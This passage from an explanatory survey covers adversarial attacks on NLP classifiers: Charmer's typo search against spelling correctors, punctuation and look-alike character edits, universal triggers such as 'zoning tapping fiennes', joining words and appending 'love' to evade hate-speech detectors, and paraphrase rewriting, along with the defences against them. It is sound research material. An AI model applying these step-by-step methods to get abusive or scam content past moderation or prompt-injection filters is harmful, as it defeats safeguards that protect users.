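Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this stronger attacker in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Their attack, Charmer, targets the corrector and the classifier as one system, searching for typos that get past both. It needs the classifier's scores but not its internals.

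Charmer can insert, delete or replace a character anywhere in the text. "Hello" has five characters and six gaps around them, so there are 11 places to edit. The program tests each place by putting a space there and recording the change in this margin:

margin = highest score of any wrong label − score of the correct label

The attack succeeds once the margin reaches zero. Charmer selects the 20 places with the greatest effect and, at each one, tries deletion and every character in its alphabet. It keeps the edit that raises the margin most. If the label hasn't changed, it repeats the process on the altered text, up to 10 edits for most texts and 20 for news items.

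Charmer takes a lot of queries. An SST sentence has about 214 places to edit on average. With an alphabet of 60 characters, for example, a single edit would take 214 queries to rank the places and 20 × 61 = 1,220 to try the candidates at the top 20, or 1,434 in total. A faster version that tries characters only at the best place would take about 275. Like other attacks that need many queries, Charmer better suits someone with a private copy of the system.

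Abad Rocamora and colleagues noticed that the earlier tests of correctors had all restricted the attacker in the same five ways. The attacker could not:

- edit the same word twice
- edit the first character of a word
- edit the last character of a word
- edit words of fewer than four characters
- use anything but lowercase English letters

They trained both defences, placed them in front of BERT and ran Charmer on SST sentences, first with all five limits and then with one lifted at a time. These are the attack success rates:

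| Limits on the attacker | Pruthi's recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| May edit a word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| May edit short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| May edit last characters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| May edit first characters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| May use other characters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Without a defence, Charmer succeeded on 96.65% of sentences within the five limits and on 100% without them. Robust encodings raise BERT's accuracy under attack from about 3% to 83% when the attacker keeps to the limits. But allowing the attacker to use a digit, a capital, a space or a punctuation mark removes nearly all of that gain.

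The design of the defences explains most of this pattern. Pruthi's recogniser relies on the first and last letters staying the same, so changing either one removes its best evidence. Robust encodings cover a particular list of typos. Inserting a digit into "fantastic" puts the word outside that list, so the attacker can turn it into the "unknown" code at will. Inserting a space is even worse, because it splits the word into two strings and the defence is designed to handle one.

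Both defences also lower accuracy on unaltered text. BERT alone classified 92.4% of the sentences correctly, compared with 88.5% with the recogniser and 83.9% with robust encodings. An operator who rarely faces attacks may not accept the 8.5 extra errors per hundred texts that robust encodings add.

Robust encodings can in principle be extended to cover changes to the first letter, but "hate", "late", "fate" and "date" would then have typos in common. If these words share a code, the classifier can't distinguish "hate" from "late", and if they don't, an attacker can use a typo to move a word from one code to another. The five limits kept such collisions rare, which is partly why the defence worked so well within them.

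Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that correctors give a false sense of robustness, and consider adversarial training more promising. The limits on character edits keep each word readable, but an attacker only needs the message as a whole to stay readable, even if a word or two does not.

### Is Charmer's success rate a fair measure?

Pruthi and colleagues' figures imply attack success rates of about 15% for one edit and 23% for two, far below the 70% that Charmer achieved against the same design within the five limits. Much of the difference probably comes from Charmer's larger edit budget. Pruthi's attack was also limited to replacement letters from neighbouring keys, while Charmer could use any lowercase letter.

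Without the limits, Charmer needed an average of only 1.28 edits to defeat the recogniser, fewer than the 1.47 it needed against BERT alone. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't depend on making many edits to a sentence.

A more serious doubt is whether every text that fools the classifier is a valid adversarial example. One edit can turn "hate" into "late" or "bad" into "rad", and a reader may then give the review a different label. Pruthi's readers judged only texts within the limits, so their judgments don't cover Charmer's freer edits. The best human evidence on freer edits comes from Li and colleagues, who showed texts altered by TextBugger to online workers. The workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. TextBugger inserts spaces and look-alike characters, which the five limits forbid, but it doesn't delete or swap first letters.

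The same study gives evidence against the claim that readers notice misspellings. When asked to mark anything suspicious, the workers found only 30.1% of the added changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. They spotted inserted spaces most easily and usually missed the digit "1" in place of the letter "l". Online writing contains so many mistakes that a few more don't stand out.

For Charmer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured similarity with a sentence encoder instead. They compared it with word-level attacks on the same BERT classifiers, without any corrector:

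| Texts | Attack | Success rate | Character edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| | TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.82 |
| | BERT-Attack | 69.6% | 12.2 | 0.87 |
| | BAE | 66.4% | 10.1 | 0.83 |
| News (AG News) | Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| | TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 |
| | BERT-Attack | 29.9% | 20.7 | 0.93 |
| | BAE | 17.1% | 15.1 | 0.97 |

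The result also holds for a larger model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta released in 2023. Against this model, the faster version of Charmer succeeded on 95.5% of film reviews and TextFooler on 85.8%.

The number of character edits is a poor basis for comparing the two kinds of attack, because replacing a word almost always takes several. The success rates aren't entirely comparable either, since the word-level attacks ran with their usual filters for meaning and grammar while Charmer had only a limit on edits. The similarity scores may also mislead, because the encoder is a neural network that typos can confuse. A low score for "f4ntastic" may mean that the spelling confuses the encoder, even if a reader would understand it. Still, these results contradict the idea that word substitution is the stronger attack on an undefended classifier.

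Charmer has no such lead when the attacker has to work on a copy of the model. Both Charmer and TextFooler were considerably less successful when their altered texts were tried on a different model, with no clear difference between the two.

### Apostrophes and hyphens

Punctuation marks are an obvious way to break the lowercase limit. In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) modified DeepWordBug to insert only punctuation inside words. In one negative film review, changing "without" to "withou't" changed the label to positive. Using just hyphens and apostrophes, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 83.8% to 17.4%, with about 75 queries per review. TextFooler lowered it further, to 9.4%, but took about 119 queries.

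Deleting all punctuation before classification turns "withou't" back into "without", but it lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews by 2.6 percentage points. Further training on text without punctuation reduces that drop to 0.6 points. Deleting punctuation does not repair a word split by an inserted space.

Narrower deletion is less effective. Deleting only the marks inside words loses 1.2 points, and the attacker can evade this by adding a space next to the mark. A rule that spares hyphens and apostrophes, because they belong in words like "don't", loses no points but lets the attacker use both.

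Formento and colleagues also tried a grammar checker. They conclude in their abstract that grammar checking does not mitigate the attack, but their film review results are more favourable. With the checker, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 19.6% to 65.6% for apostrophes and from 33.4% to 66.8% for hyphens. The benefit varied widely across datasets and models, so the checker is a partial defence.

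Punctuation also lets an attacker alter most of the words in a message and still be understood, while random letters would make it unreadable. Two people who read lists of heavily altered words aloud managed 63 words per minute when the insertions were apostrophes, compared with 87 for normal spelling. When the insertions were random letters, they managed seven and got most of them wrong. Two readers are too few for exact figures, but the gap is very large.

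### Look-alike letters, invisible characters and normalisation

Some character-level changes are hardly spelling mistakes. If an attacker adds invisible characters, as Boucher and colleagues did, or replaces the Latin letter "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike, a reader sees nothing to correct.

The natural defence is normalisation, which converts characters to a standard form before the text reaches the classifier. A program can delete invisible characters and use a fixed table to replace look-alikes from other alphabets. Unlike spelling correction, normalisation doesn't involve guessing which word the writer meant, so it should be much more reliable against this group of attacks.

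Character normalization needs exceptions. Some languages and many emoji use invisible joining characters legitimately, and a table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a message in Russian. Digits are harder, because "0" is an "o" in "netw0rk" but a zero in "10". Converting every digit that resembles a letter would turn the claim code "KL341" in a spam message into "KLeal".

Odd spelling can be a sign of spam, so normalisation can also make spam harder to detect. *Evasion Attacks*, a small classroom-style study, tested a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, that was 98.75% accurate on text messages. The researchers changed a few spam messages in fixed ways, such as writing "netw0rk cust0mer", adding spaces and appending "Thanks for your time." In the examples shown, none of these changes made the filter reclassify spam as legitimate. The filter originally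 missed one spam message, caught it after the character substitutions, and missed it again after normalisation.

The study didn't search for damaging edits, so we can't infer from it how the filter would fare against Charmer. It does show that arbitrary misspellings may have no effect. The high success rates elsewhere come from programs that test many edits and keep the most damaging ones.

Normalisation wouldn't have stopped Charmer either, because Charmer used only characters that already occurred in the dataset. Even if a program could convert every text to lowercase English letters, the attacker could still change the first letter of a word. Being allowed to do that was enough for Charmer to defeat both correctors on most sentences.

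### Correction by language models

Pruthi's recogniser is a small network from 2019, and a modern language model can draw on far more knowledge of context. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The prompt instructs the model to look for suspicious characters, words and sentence structure, then return a cleaned text and an explanation. The cleaned text goes to the classifier, GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model.

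The attack, PromptAttack, uses a language model to alter the text at several levels. Cleaning lowered its average success rate over three short-text tasks from 37.3% to 24.2%, and that of a stronger version from 42.9% to 24.3%. On SST reviews, the stronger version still succeeded 48.6% of the time after cleaning, down from 75.2%. On longer IMDB reviews, the success rate fell less, from 38.7% to 30.1%. These gains are modest, but the attack includes word changes as well as typos, so the results may understate how well the model corrects spelling.

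The published examples show both the strength and the danger of the method. The model changed "gurl" to "girl". It also changed "gaol" to "goal" in a question about New Year's resolutions, where a dictionary check could miss the mistake because "gaol" is a real word. In a mostly favourable review that ended with "I hate the movie", it replaced "hate" with "love". If the reviewer did hate the film, this change would reverse their opinion, and an attack success rate doesn't count such errors on texts that nobody has attacked.

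*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a simpler corrector on misspelled input to language models. A detector flagged improbable words, and a program replaced each with the most frequent dictionary word within two edits. This restored 67% of the misspelled words. But when four models were tested on school mathematics problems and yes-or-no questions, the corrector didn't significantly recover accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and it made accuracy significantly worse in one. With 100 questions per combination, the test could easily miss a small benefit. The result fits Pruthi and colleagues' finding that restoring more words doesn't guarantee better protection.

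The 2026 study used random typos, and Guan and colleagues tested their cleaner on texts designed to fool only the classifier. Charmer defeated the older correctors by searching for typos that got past both the corrector and the classifier. A language model that corrects spelling would have to withstand the same kind of search.

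## How well does one fixed text work against every input?

The attacks described so far require a new search for every message. With a universal trigger, the attacker searches once, adds the same words to every later message and needs no further queries. Three added words made some older classifiers mislabel most film reviews of a given class, but triggers were much less effective against classifiers built on BERT, especially on news.

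Using one fixed text for every input saves many queries. GAversary needed an average of 133 queries to alter one film review, so a spammer with 10,000 messages of similar difficulty would need about 1.3 million. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, add that whoever finds a trigger can publish it, and anyone can then use it without technical skill or access to the model.

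### How the search works

Suppose an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to label positive reviews as negative. Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger t that minimises an average over many positive reviews x:

average loss = mean over x of L(negative, f(t + x))

Here t + x is the review with the trigger in front, and f is the classifier. The loss L is small when the classifier gives the attacker's label a high probability. The usual choice is L = −log(probability), so a review with a 2% probability of "negative" has a loss of 3.9, and one with a 90% probability has a loss of 0.1.

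The search starts with a meaningless trigger such as "the the the". To improve it, the program could try every word in the vocabulary at each position, but that would mean running the classifier on the whole batch of reviews tens of thousands of times. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each swap instead:

estimated change in loss = (e_new − e_old) · g

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current word and its replacement, and g is the gradient of the average loss at that position. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "the" has the embedding (0.2, 0.1) and g is (−2, 1). A candidate at (0.7, 0.0) differs from "the" by (0.5, −0.1), so the estimated change in loss is 0.5 × (−2) + (−0.1) × 1 = −1.1. For another candidate at (0.3, 0.4), it is +0.1. Only the first candidate should bring the classifier closer to the wrong label.

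One gradient calculation ranks the whole vocabulary in this way. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, which may be wrong for distant words. The program therefore tests the 20 top-ranked candidates on the reviews and keeps the most effective one. It then moves to the next position and repeats the process until the trigger stops improving.

Behjati and colleagues independently proposed universal attacks on text classifiers in the same year. Their method moves the trigger's embeddings along the gradient and then picks the nearest real words, as Li, Liu and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*. Wallace and colleagues tried a similar procedure and found it took longer to reach a good trigger.

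An attacker who must use one text on every input can never succeed more often than one who can try every text from the same set on each input. Suppose trigger A fools the classifier on reviews 1 and 2, and trigger B fools it on reviews 2 and 3. An attacker who can choose a trigger for each review succeeds on all three, but one who must use the same trigger throughout succeeds on only two. A universal trigger that succeeds half the time may therefore reveal a more general weakness than an input-specific attack with the same success rate.

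### Success by task, length and model

Wallace and colleagues first attacked an LSTM trained on film reviews from SST. They barred obvious sentiment words, since adding "amazing" to a bad review would be a trivial attack. Placing "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, an attack success rate of roughly 66%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%, a success rate of roughly 73%. Longer triggers were more effective. On positive reviews, a single word reduced accuracy to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

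A single word was even more effective in natural language inference, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the implied sentences as contradictions. On pairs that were already contradictions, the best triggers lowered average accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model.

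Wallace and colleagues trace this difference to the training data. In the SNLI dataset, "nobody" has a stronger statistical association with the "contradiction" label than any other word. They also skipped the gradient search and picked words with very strong associations. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut one model's accuracy on implied sentences to below 4%. An attacker who knows the training data can therefore find a trigger by counting words. To make a model mistake a contradiction for an implication, an attacker would probably need to make the second sentence share more words with the first, and a fixed trigger can't do that for every pair.

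Li and colleagues give the widest comparison of models. In 2021 they ran Wallace's method with three-word triggers on three kinds of network, which received their word embeddings from different sources. GloVe, unlike BERT, gives each word one fixed embedding whatever the context. Self-attention, the mechanism inside BERT, lets a network weigh every word in a text against every other. These are the attack success rates for a selection of the models:

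| Network | Embeddings | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | GloVe | 100% | 91% | 88% |
| Convolutional | BERT | 25% | 24% | 4% |
| LSTM | GloVe | 43% | 81% | 30% |
| LSTM | BERT | 43% | 16% | 0% |
| Self-attention | GloVe | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Self-attention | BERT | 16% | 10% | 0% |

Triggers seldom succeeded against any BERT model on news, but they often succeeded against the convolutional network with GloVe. The low figures are hard to generalise for two reasons. Li and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier returned one chosen wrong label, which was "business" for news, so an item that moved from sport to technology counted as a failure. They also kept BERT's embeddings fixed, whereas developers usually train BERT further on the task. They calculated the success rate over all test texts without the chosen label, including any that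 the classifier had already misclassified.

A fair comparison with word substitution would run both attacks on the same classifier and data, and count successes the same way. The trigger experiments of Wallace, Li and their colleagues include no word-substitution attack, and the TextFooler experiments in *Is BERT Really Robust?* use different models and a different success criterion, so these results can't be used to rank the two attacks. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), which covers images as well as text, simply calls the early trigger methods for text classifiers successful.

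### Triggers that read more naturally

Both a person and a simple program can detect that "zoning tapping fiennes" is unusual. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that its three words have an average frequency of 14 in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. A filter could reject any text that opens with a run of such rare words.

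Their own method, Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), searches among phrases that a text generator can produce. The generator learned from a large collection of English sentences to turn a list of random numbers into a short phrase. NUTS uses the classifier's gradient to adjust these numbers, but keeps them within a fixed distance of their starting values, because larger changes tend to produce garbled phrases. It runs from 256 starting points and chooses the phrase with the lowest score:

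score = classifier accuracy + 0.05 × language-model loss

The second term measures how improbable the phrase is under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Suppose one phrase reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.20 and has a GPT-2 loss of 6.7, for a score of 0.535. Another reduces accuracy to 0.10 but has a loss of 9.0, for a score of 0.55. NUTS would select the first phrase because its score is lower, even though the second reduces accuracy more.

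Song and colleagues tested NUTS and Wallace's search on the same LSTM. To check whether the gradient matters, they also generated 256 random triggers of each kind and kept the most damaging one. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy on SST reviews with each trigger added to the front.

| Trigger | Positive, 3 words | Positive, 8 words | Negative, 3 words | Negative, 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
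| Wallace's search | 18.9% | 15.5% | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| NUTS | 43.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 8.6% |
| Best random words | 49.2% | 41.6% | 32.8% | 20.1% |
| Best random phrase | 54.5% | 43.2% | 66.8% | 39.7% |

Natural wording makes a trigger somewhat less effective, but the eight-word NUTS trigger still made the classifier wrong on more than 90% of the negative reviews. Surprisingly, an attacker without gradients cut accuracy on negative reviews to 20.1% just by trying 256 strings of eight random words and keeping the best. Finding the best string still takes many classifications, so the method suits an attacker with a private copy of the classifier.

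The triggers also worked on reviews not used in the search. The three-word NUTS trigger for negative reviews, "combined energy efficiency", reduced accuracy to 21.3% on the reviews used in the search and 20.0% on new ones. The full search for an SST trigger took about two minutes on one graphics processor.

Automatic checks found the NUTS triggers less suspicious, though the margin was sometimes small. One grammar checker found errors in 12.5% of the words in the SST triggers, compared with 15.6% for Wallace's method, and another gave 21.9% and 28.1%. People saw a clearer difference. Asked to choose the more natural of two triggers, raters picked the NUTS trigger 77.8% of the time and the other 10.9%, and were otherwise unsure. With the triggers attached to ordinary texts, the preference for NUTS fell to 61.2%. When raters judged texts one at a time, these were the results:

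| Text | Judged natural | Judged unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.1% | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| With NUTS trigger | 44.3% | 50.5% | 5.2% |
| With trigger from Wallace's search | 22.8% | 72.0% | 5.2% |

A phrase can be good English and still look out of place at the start of a film review. NUTS triggers would therefore draw an alert moderator's attention more often than ordinary text would, but about half the time a reader would not object.

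Another way for software to detect triggers is to use decoys, like the honeypots that security engineers set up to attract intruders. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) build several deliberate weaknesses, or trapdoors, into the classifier, so that a search for triggers tends to find one of them. The operator can then recognise texts that exploit a trapdoor. In most of their tests, this caught up to 99% of trigger attacks, with false alarms on less than 2% of ordinary texts. Le and colleagues accept that triggers can reduce accuracy on a class to nearly zero, so their result is evidence only that operators can catch them.

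Reusing one text also makes the attack easier to block, because an operator who has seen a trigger a few times can filter out that exact phrase. The attacker can switch to another trigger, but each replacement takes a new search. Wallace and colleagues found that searches from different starting points ended with similar losses, which they take as a sign that many effective triggers exist.

### Do triggers work on a different classifier?

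An attacker without access to the target has to find the trigger on a substitute model. In the inference experiments, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on two models and tested them on a third, which used a different kind of embedding. The trigger "nobody" reduced the third model's accuracy on implied sentences from 90.9% to 0.5%, about as low as on the other two. All three were trained on the same dataset, so they probably learned the same bias from it, treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

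Triggers transferred less evenly for film reviews. Song and colleagues found natural triggers on an LSTM and tried them on a BERT classifier. Its accuracy fell by 51 percentage points on negative reviews, from 91% to about 40%, but by only 14 points on positive ones. Triggers found on the short reviews in SST lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on the longer IMDB reviews by 18 to 29 points.

Li and colleagues found that shared embeddings matter more for transfer than shared architecture. They measured transfer by dividing a trigger's success rate on a new model by the success rate of a trigger made for that model, so a value of 1 means the two work equally well. On film reviews, triggers made for an LSTM with GloVe embeddings scored 0.96 on a convolutional network and 1.0 on a self-attention network, both of which also used GloVe. The same triggers scored between 0.02 and 0.12 on the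 three models with BERT embeddings.

Triggers made for an LSTM with BERT embeddings scored 1.56 on the self-attention network with BERT embeddings, which means they worked better than triggers made for that network. Their success rate was still only about 23%, because triggers made for that network rarely succeeded. On Yelp reviews the triggers transferred less reliably. Those made for the GloVe LSTM scored only 0.31 on the convolutional network with the same embeddings, and 0.73 on the self-attention network.

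Many companies build classifiers on publicly available models, so an attacker who guesses the right model may have the same embeddings as the classifier. Li and colleagues also reduced what the attacker needs to know about the data. Their search can work from a single review, which the attacker could write by hand, and on film reviews it found 76% of the trigger words that Wallace's search found. But it failed on some networks, including the GloVe convolutional network on Yelp, where the success rate fell from 91% to at most 37%.

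### Does an added trigger change the right answer?

A trigger leaves the original words intact, but the original label may no longer fit the complete text. When Song and colleagues ran Wallace's search on negative SST reviews, it produced the trigger "vividly riveting soar". The list they used to filter out sentiment words evidently missed "riveting", which a reader might take as praise.

The problem is worse in natural language inference. "A man is playing a guitar" implies "a man is making music", but NUTS adds "he was jailed" to the front of the second sentence, and nothing in the first sentence implies that. A classifier that no longer labels the pair as an implication may well be right. Accuracy on implied sentences falls to almost zero, but many of the texts behind that fall are probably not valid adversarial examples. The share of valid examples is unknown because Song and colleagues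 asked raters whether the texts looked natural, not which label was correct.

This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in content moderation. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, observe that adding an insult to a friendly comment makes it hateful, but adding friendly words to an insult may leave it just as hateful. The same is true of adding a harmless sentence to the end of a scam message. An attacker trying to get such a message past a classifier can therefore add irrelevant text without defeating the message's purpose.

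### Removing the spaces and adding "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues attacked seven hate-speech detectors without any search, by deleting every space in a comment and appending the word "love". "It's stupid and wrong" would become "It'sstupidandwrong love". People can still work out what this says, but a detector with a fixed vocabulary of whole words processes it as one unknown token followed by "love", a word that rarely occurs in hateful comments.

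The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of hateful comments that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The five word-based detectors scored between 0.36 and 0.79 before the attack and 0.01 or less after it. The two that used character sequences fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The attack also lowered Google Perspective's toxicity scores for nine insulting sentences from at least 0.88 to between 0.15 and 0.37, below the service's limit of 0.40 for "unlikely to be considered toxic".

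Most of the drop came from deleting the spaces, which alone reduced the word-based detectors' scores to 0.01 or less and the character-based detectors' scores to about 0.55. "Love" is added in case a detector associates unknown tokens with hate. Added words can also lower scores sharply when the spaces are left intact. In a separate test, Gröndahl and colleagues appended 10 to 50 random common English words to each hateful comment, and the character-based detectors' scores fell to 0.48 and 0.50.

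The two parts of the attack, adding words and removing spaces, need different defences. Training on comments with extra words restored most detectors to near their original scores. It did not help word-based detectors when the spaces were removed, because each joined-up comment is a new, unknown token. Character-based detectors can ignore spaces altogether, which lowers F1 by at most 0.03.

The near-total failure of the word-based detectors reflects the technology of 2018. BERT would split "It'sstupidandwrong" into fragments, some of which might still resemble the original words. The attack is also hard to classify as a character, word or sentence attack, because it combines a character-level edit (deleting spaces) with a fixed text added to every input ("love").

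### One word in the best position

Xu and colleagues studied something between a universal trigger and a word substitution. A sentence counts towards a word's flip capability κ if the word changes the label in at least one position, and that position may differ from sentence to sentence. Take four business news items that a classifier labels correctly, and put "online" in place of each word in turn:

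| Item | Positions where "online" changes the label | Counts towards κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | third | yes |
| 2 | first, fifth | yes |
| 3 | none | no |
| 4 | none | no |

Here κ("online") = 2/4, or 50%. Item 2 counts once, although two positions work. An attacker who always replaced the first word with "online" would fool the classifier only on item 2, or 25% of the time. A high κ therefore doesn't mean that a word works in a fixed position, as a universal trigger must.

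On a BERT classifier, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip the classification of at least 6.5% of the news items in AG News and at least 12.4% of the film reviews in MR. This share, κ, doesn't measure whether the altered text is fluent or keeps its original meaning.

SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues built on this measure, also checks similarity to the original and fluency. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ, tries them at different positions in a sentence, and collects up to 50 versions that change the label. It then picks the version that best balances the two. Against a BERT classifier, its success rate was 82.7% on news and 93.5% on film reviews, counting only versions with a similarity above 0.8. With the same classifier and limit, TextFooler reached 65.2% and 72.4%, although it could change several words. Human raters judged that 87% of the altered news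 items and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label.

These rates measure how often at least one of 50 words succeeds, so the rate for any single word can be lower. If a second word in the example above could flip items 1 and 3, each word would have a κ of 50%, but an attacker who could use either would succeed on three of the four items, or 75%. The attacker also has to test candidate words against the classifier for every sentence, which a universal trigger avoids.

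Xu and colleagues estimate κ with gradients, which requires white-box access. In principle, anyone could measure it from the labels alone, but that would require an enormous number of queries. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could calculate the most effective words and leak them to people without white-box access. Retraining BERT on examples with damaging single-word changes lowered SP-Attack's success rate to 33.7% on news and 61.8% on film reviews.

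### Trigger experiments in 2026

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) again aims for triggers that read like sensible phrases, using parts of speech and a language model's estimate of the wording's probability. The researchers also retrain classifiers on these triggers to make them more resistant. The experiments cover only sentiment, where triggers had already worked well in 2019.

Security filters are a more relevant target. *TROPT* (2026), an open framework for optimising text, tests one fixed trigger against a publicly available classifier that screens messages to language models for hidden instructions. The test messages were not used in the search for the trigger.

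## Can an attacker rewrite the whole sentence instead?

A universal trigger has to work on every message, but an attacker who rewrites a sentence can reorder it, replace any phrase, and make different changes to the next message. The failure of triggers against some BERT classifiers is therefore no evidence about whether rewriting works.

Early rewriting programs were clumsy and often changed the meaning. Language models have made fluent rewriting easy. In a 2026 experiment, an attack limited to ten queries per claim succeeded 20% to 40% of the time against three modern fact-checking systems. But no human readers checked whether the successful rewrites still made the original claim, so some of those successes may not be errors by the systems.

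### Early rewriting methods

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that rewrites a sentence to fit a grammatical template chosen by the user. Given a template with a prepositional phrase followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, the program turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A classifier that had labelled the original correctly mislabelled the paraphrase.

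The program learned from more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. Each pair consisted of a sentence from a Czech-English collection and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser marked the grammatical structure of each sentence, so the program could learn to change one structure into another.

Iyyer and colleagues attacked LSTM networks trained to judge film reviews from the SST dataset or to decide how two short sentences from the SICK dataset relate in meaning. They generated paraphrases of each text from ten random templates and discarded those that differed too much from the original. They counted a text as broken if the classifier labelled it correctly but mislabelled at least one paraphrase. For comparison, they also translated each text into Czech and back, and tried the ten most probable results. Crowd workers then labelled 100 of the successful paraphrases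 from each method.

| Task | Method | Texts broken | Paraphrases judged valid | Texts broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Chosen structure | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Film reviews | Translation and back | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Sentence pairs | Chosen structure | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Sentence pairs | Translation and back | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Changing the structure broke 41.8% of the film reviews, about twice as many as translation, which mostly replaced individual words. However, workers gave the original label to only 77.1% of the successful paraphrases, which suggests that the program found a genuine error for roughly 32% of the reviews. The program got no feedback from the classifier, so an attacker who adjusted the paraphrases after each failure could probably do better.

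The last column shows the results after Iyyer and colleagues added paraphrases to the training data. For the structural method, this reduced the number of broken texts and barely lowered accuracy on ordinary texts. They caution that the test used the same templates as the training, so a classifier may still fail on other structures.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, took a more limited approach. They found individual rewrites that kept the meaning but changed a model's answer, then generalised them into replacement rules that work on many texts, such as changing "what is" to "what's". Like a universal trigger, a rule is reusable, but it rewords existing text instead of adding to it. In user studies, the rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found, and retraining the models on altered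 texts reduced the errors. The method was meant for finding bugs, and its small changes are far from a full rewrite.

The method in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* makes larger changes by replacing one word, or part of a word, at a time. The program hides a random word and asks BERT for likely replacements. It multiplies each candidate's probability by a weight that depends on how similar the new sentence would be to the original:

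weight = exp(−s × shortfall)

The shortfall is how far the similarity falls below a threshold, and s sets how strict the program is. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and s is 100. A candidate with a probability of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.93 has a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135, and a final score of 0.04. A candidate with a probability of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.96 has no shortfall, so it keeps its score of 0.10 and is more likely to be chosen. After many such steps, the sentence can have a different structure. For example, "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" became "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the classifier changed its label from world news to business.

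The researchers trained a separate version of BERT for each label, using only texts without that label, to push the rewrite towards a wrong label. They report a higher success rate than TextFooler's on all six datasets they tested, under the same limits on grammar and similarity.

### Why rewriting seemed impractical

These methods were hard to control. When Iyyer and colleagues used templates to request a sentence structure, only 51.6% of the paraphrases had that structure. In a separate quality test, workers judged that 18.3% of the outputs were not paraphrases and another 19.3% were ungrammatical. An unsuitable template could produce nonsense, as when one turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into a question about getting a good burglar.

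The search was also slow and poorly guided. When an attack rewrites a whole sentence, the attacker can't tell from the score which part of the rewrite made the difference, as they can when a word-level attack changes a single word. BERT sampling makes smaller changes, but it needs many of them, over several rounds, to finish one sentence.

Finally, a rewrite can easily lose part of the content. Iyyer and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may drop negations and informative clauses. In one of their examples, a review called a film "moody, heartbreaking", and the paraphrase left out both words.

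The similarity check in the BERT sampling method could miss more serious changes. It adds up the embeddings of all but the very common words in each sentence and compares the totals. Word order doesn't affect a total, so "the Eagles beat the Browns" and "the Browns beat the Eagles" are identical by this measure. In one published example, the original text is an article about an American football game that the Eagles won 34 to 31, with their quarterback throwing four touchdown passes. In the rewrite, a team "routs the Eagles" and the score is 21 to 22. The researchers present the rewrite as similar in meaning to the original.

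### When the classifier's new label is right

Another of their examples begins "Nokia plans to boost memory for phones" and describes handsets with hard disks. The classifier labelled it technology. The rewrite begins "Nokia adds to growing US mobile market", and the classifier labelled it business. This counts as a successful attack, but an editor might well file the new version under business too.

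The same thing can happen when an attacker softens an abusive comment. Here is an invented example for a toxicity detector:

| Version | Text | Correct label | Detector's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | You're an idiot and nobody here wants to hear from you. | toxic | toxic |
| Paraphrase | Nobody here wants to hear from an idiot like you. | toxic | not toxic |
| Softened | Some people here may not find your comments helpful. | not toxic | not toxic |

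The paraphrase is just as insulting as the original, so the detector is wrong to let it through. The softened version is a mild criticism, and the detector is right to allow it. An attack program that keeps the original label for every rewrite would count both as successes.

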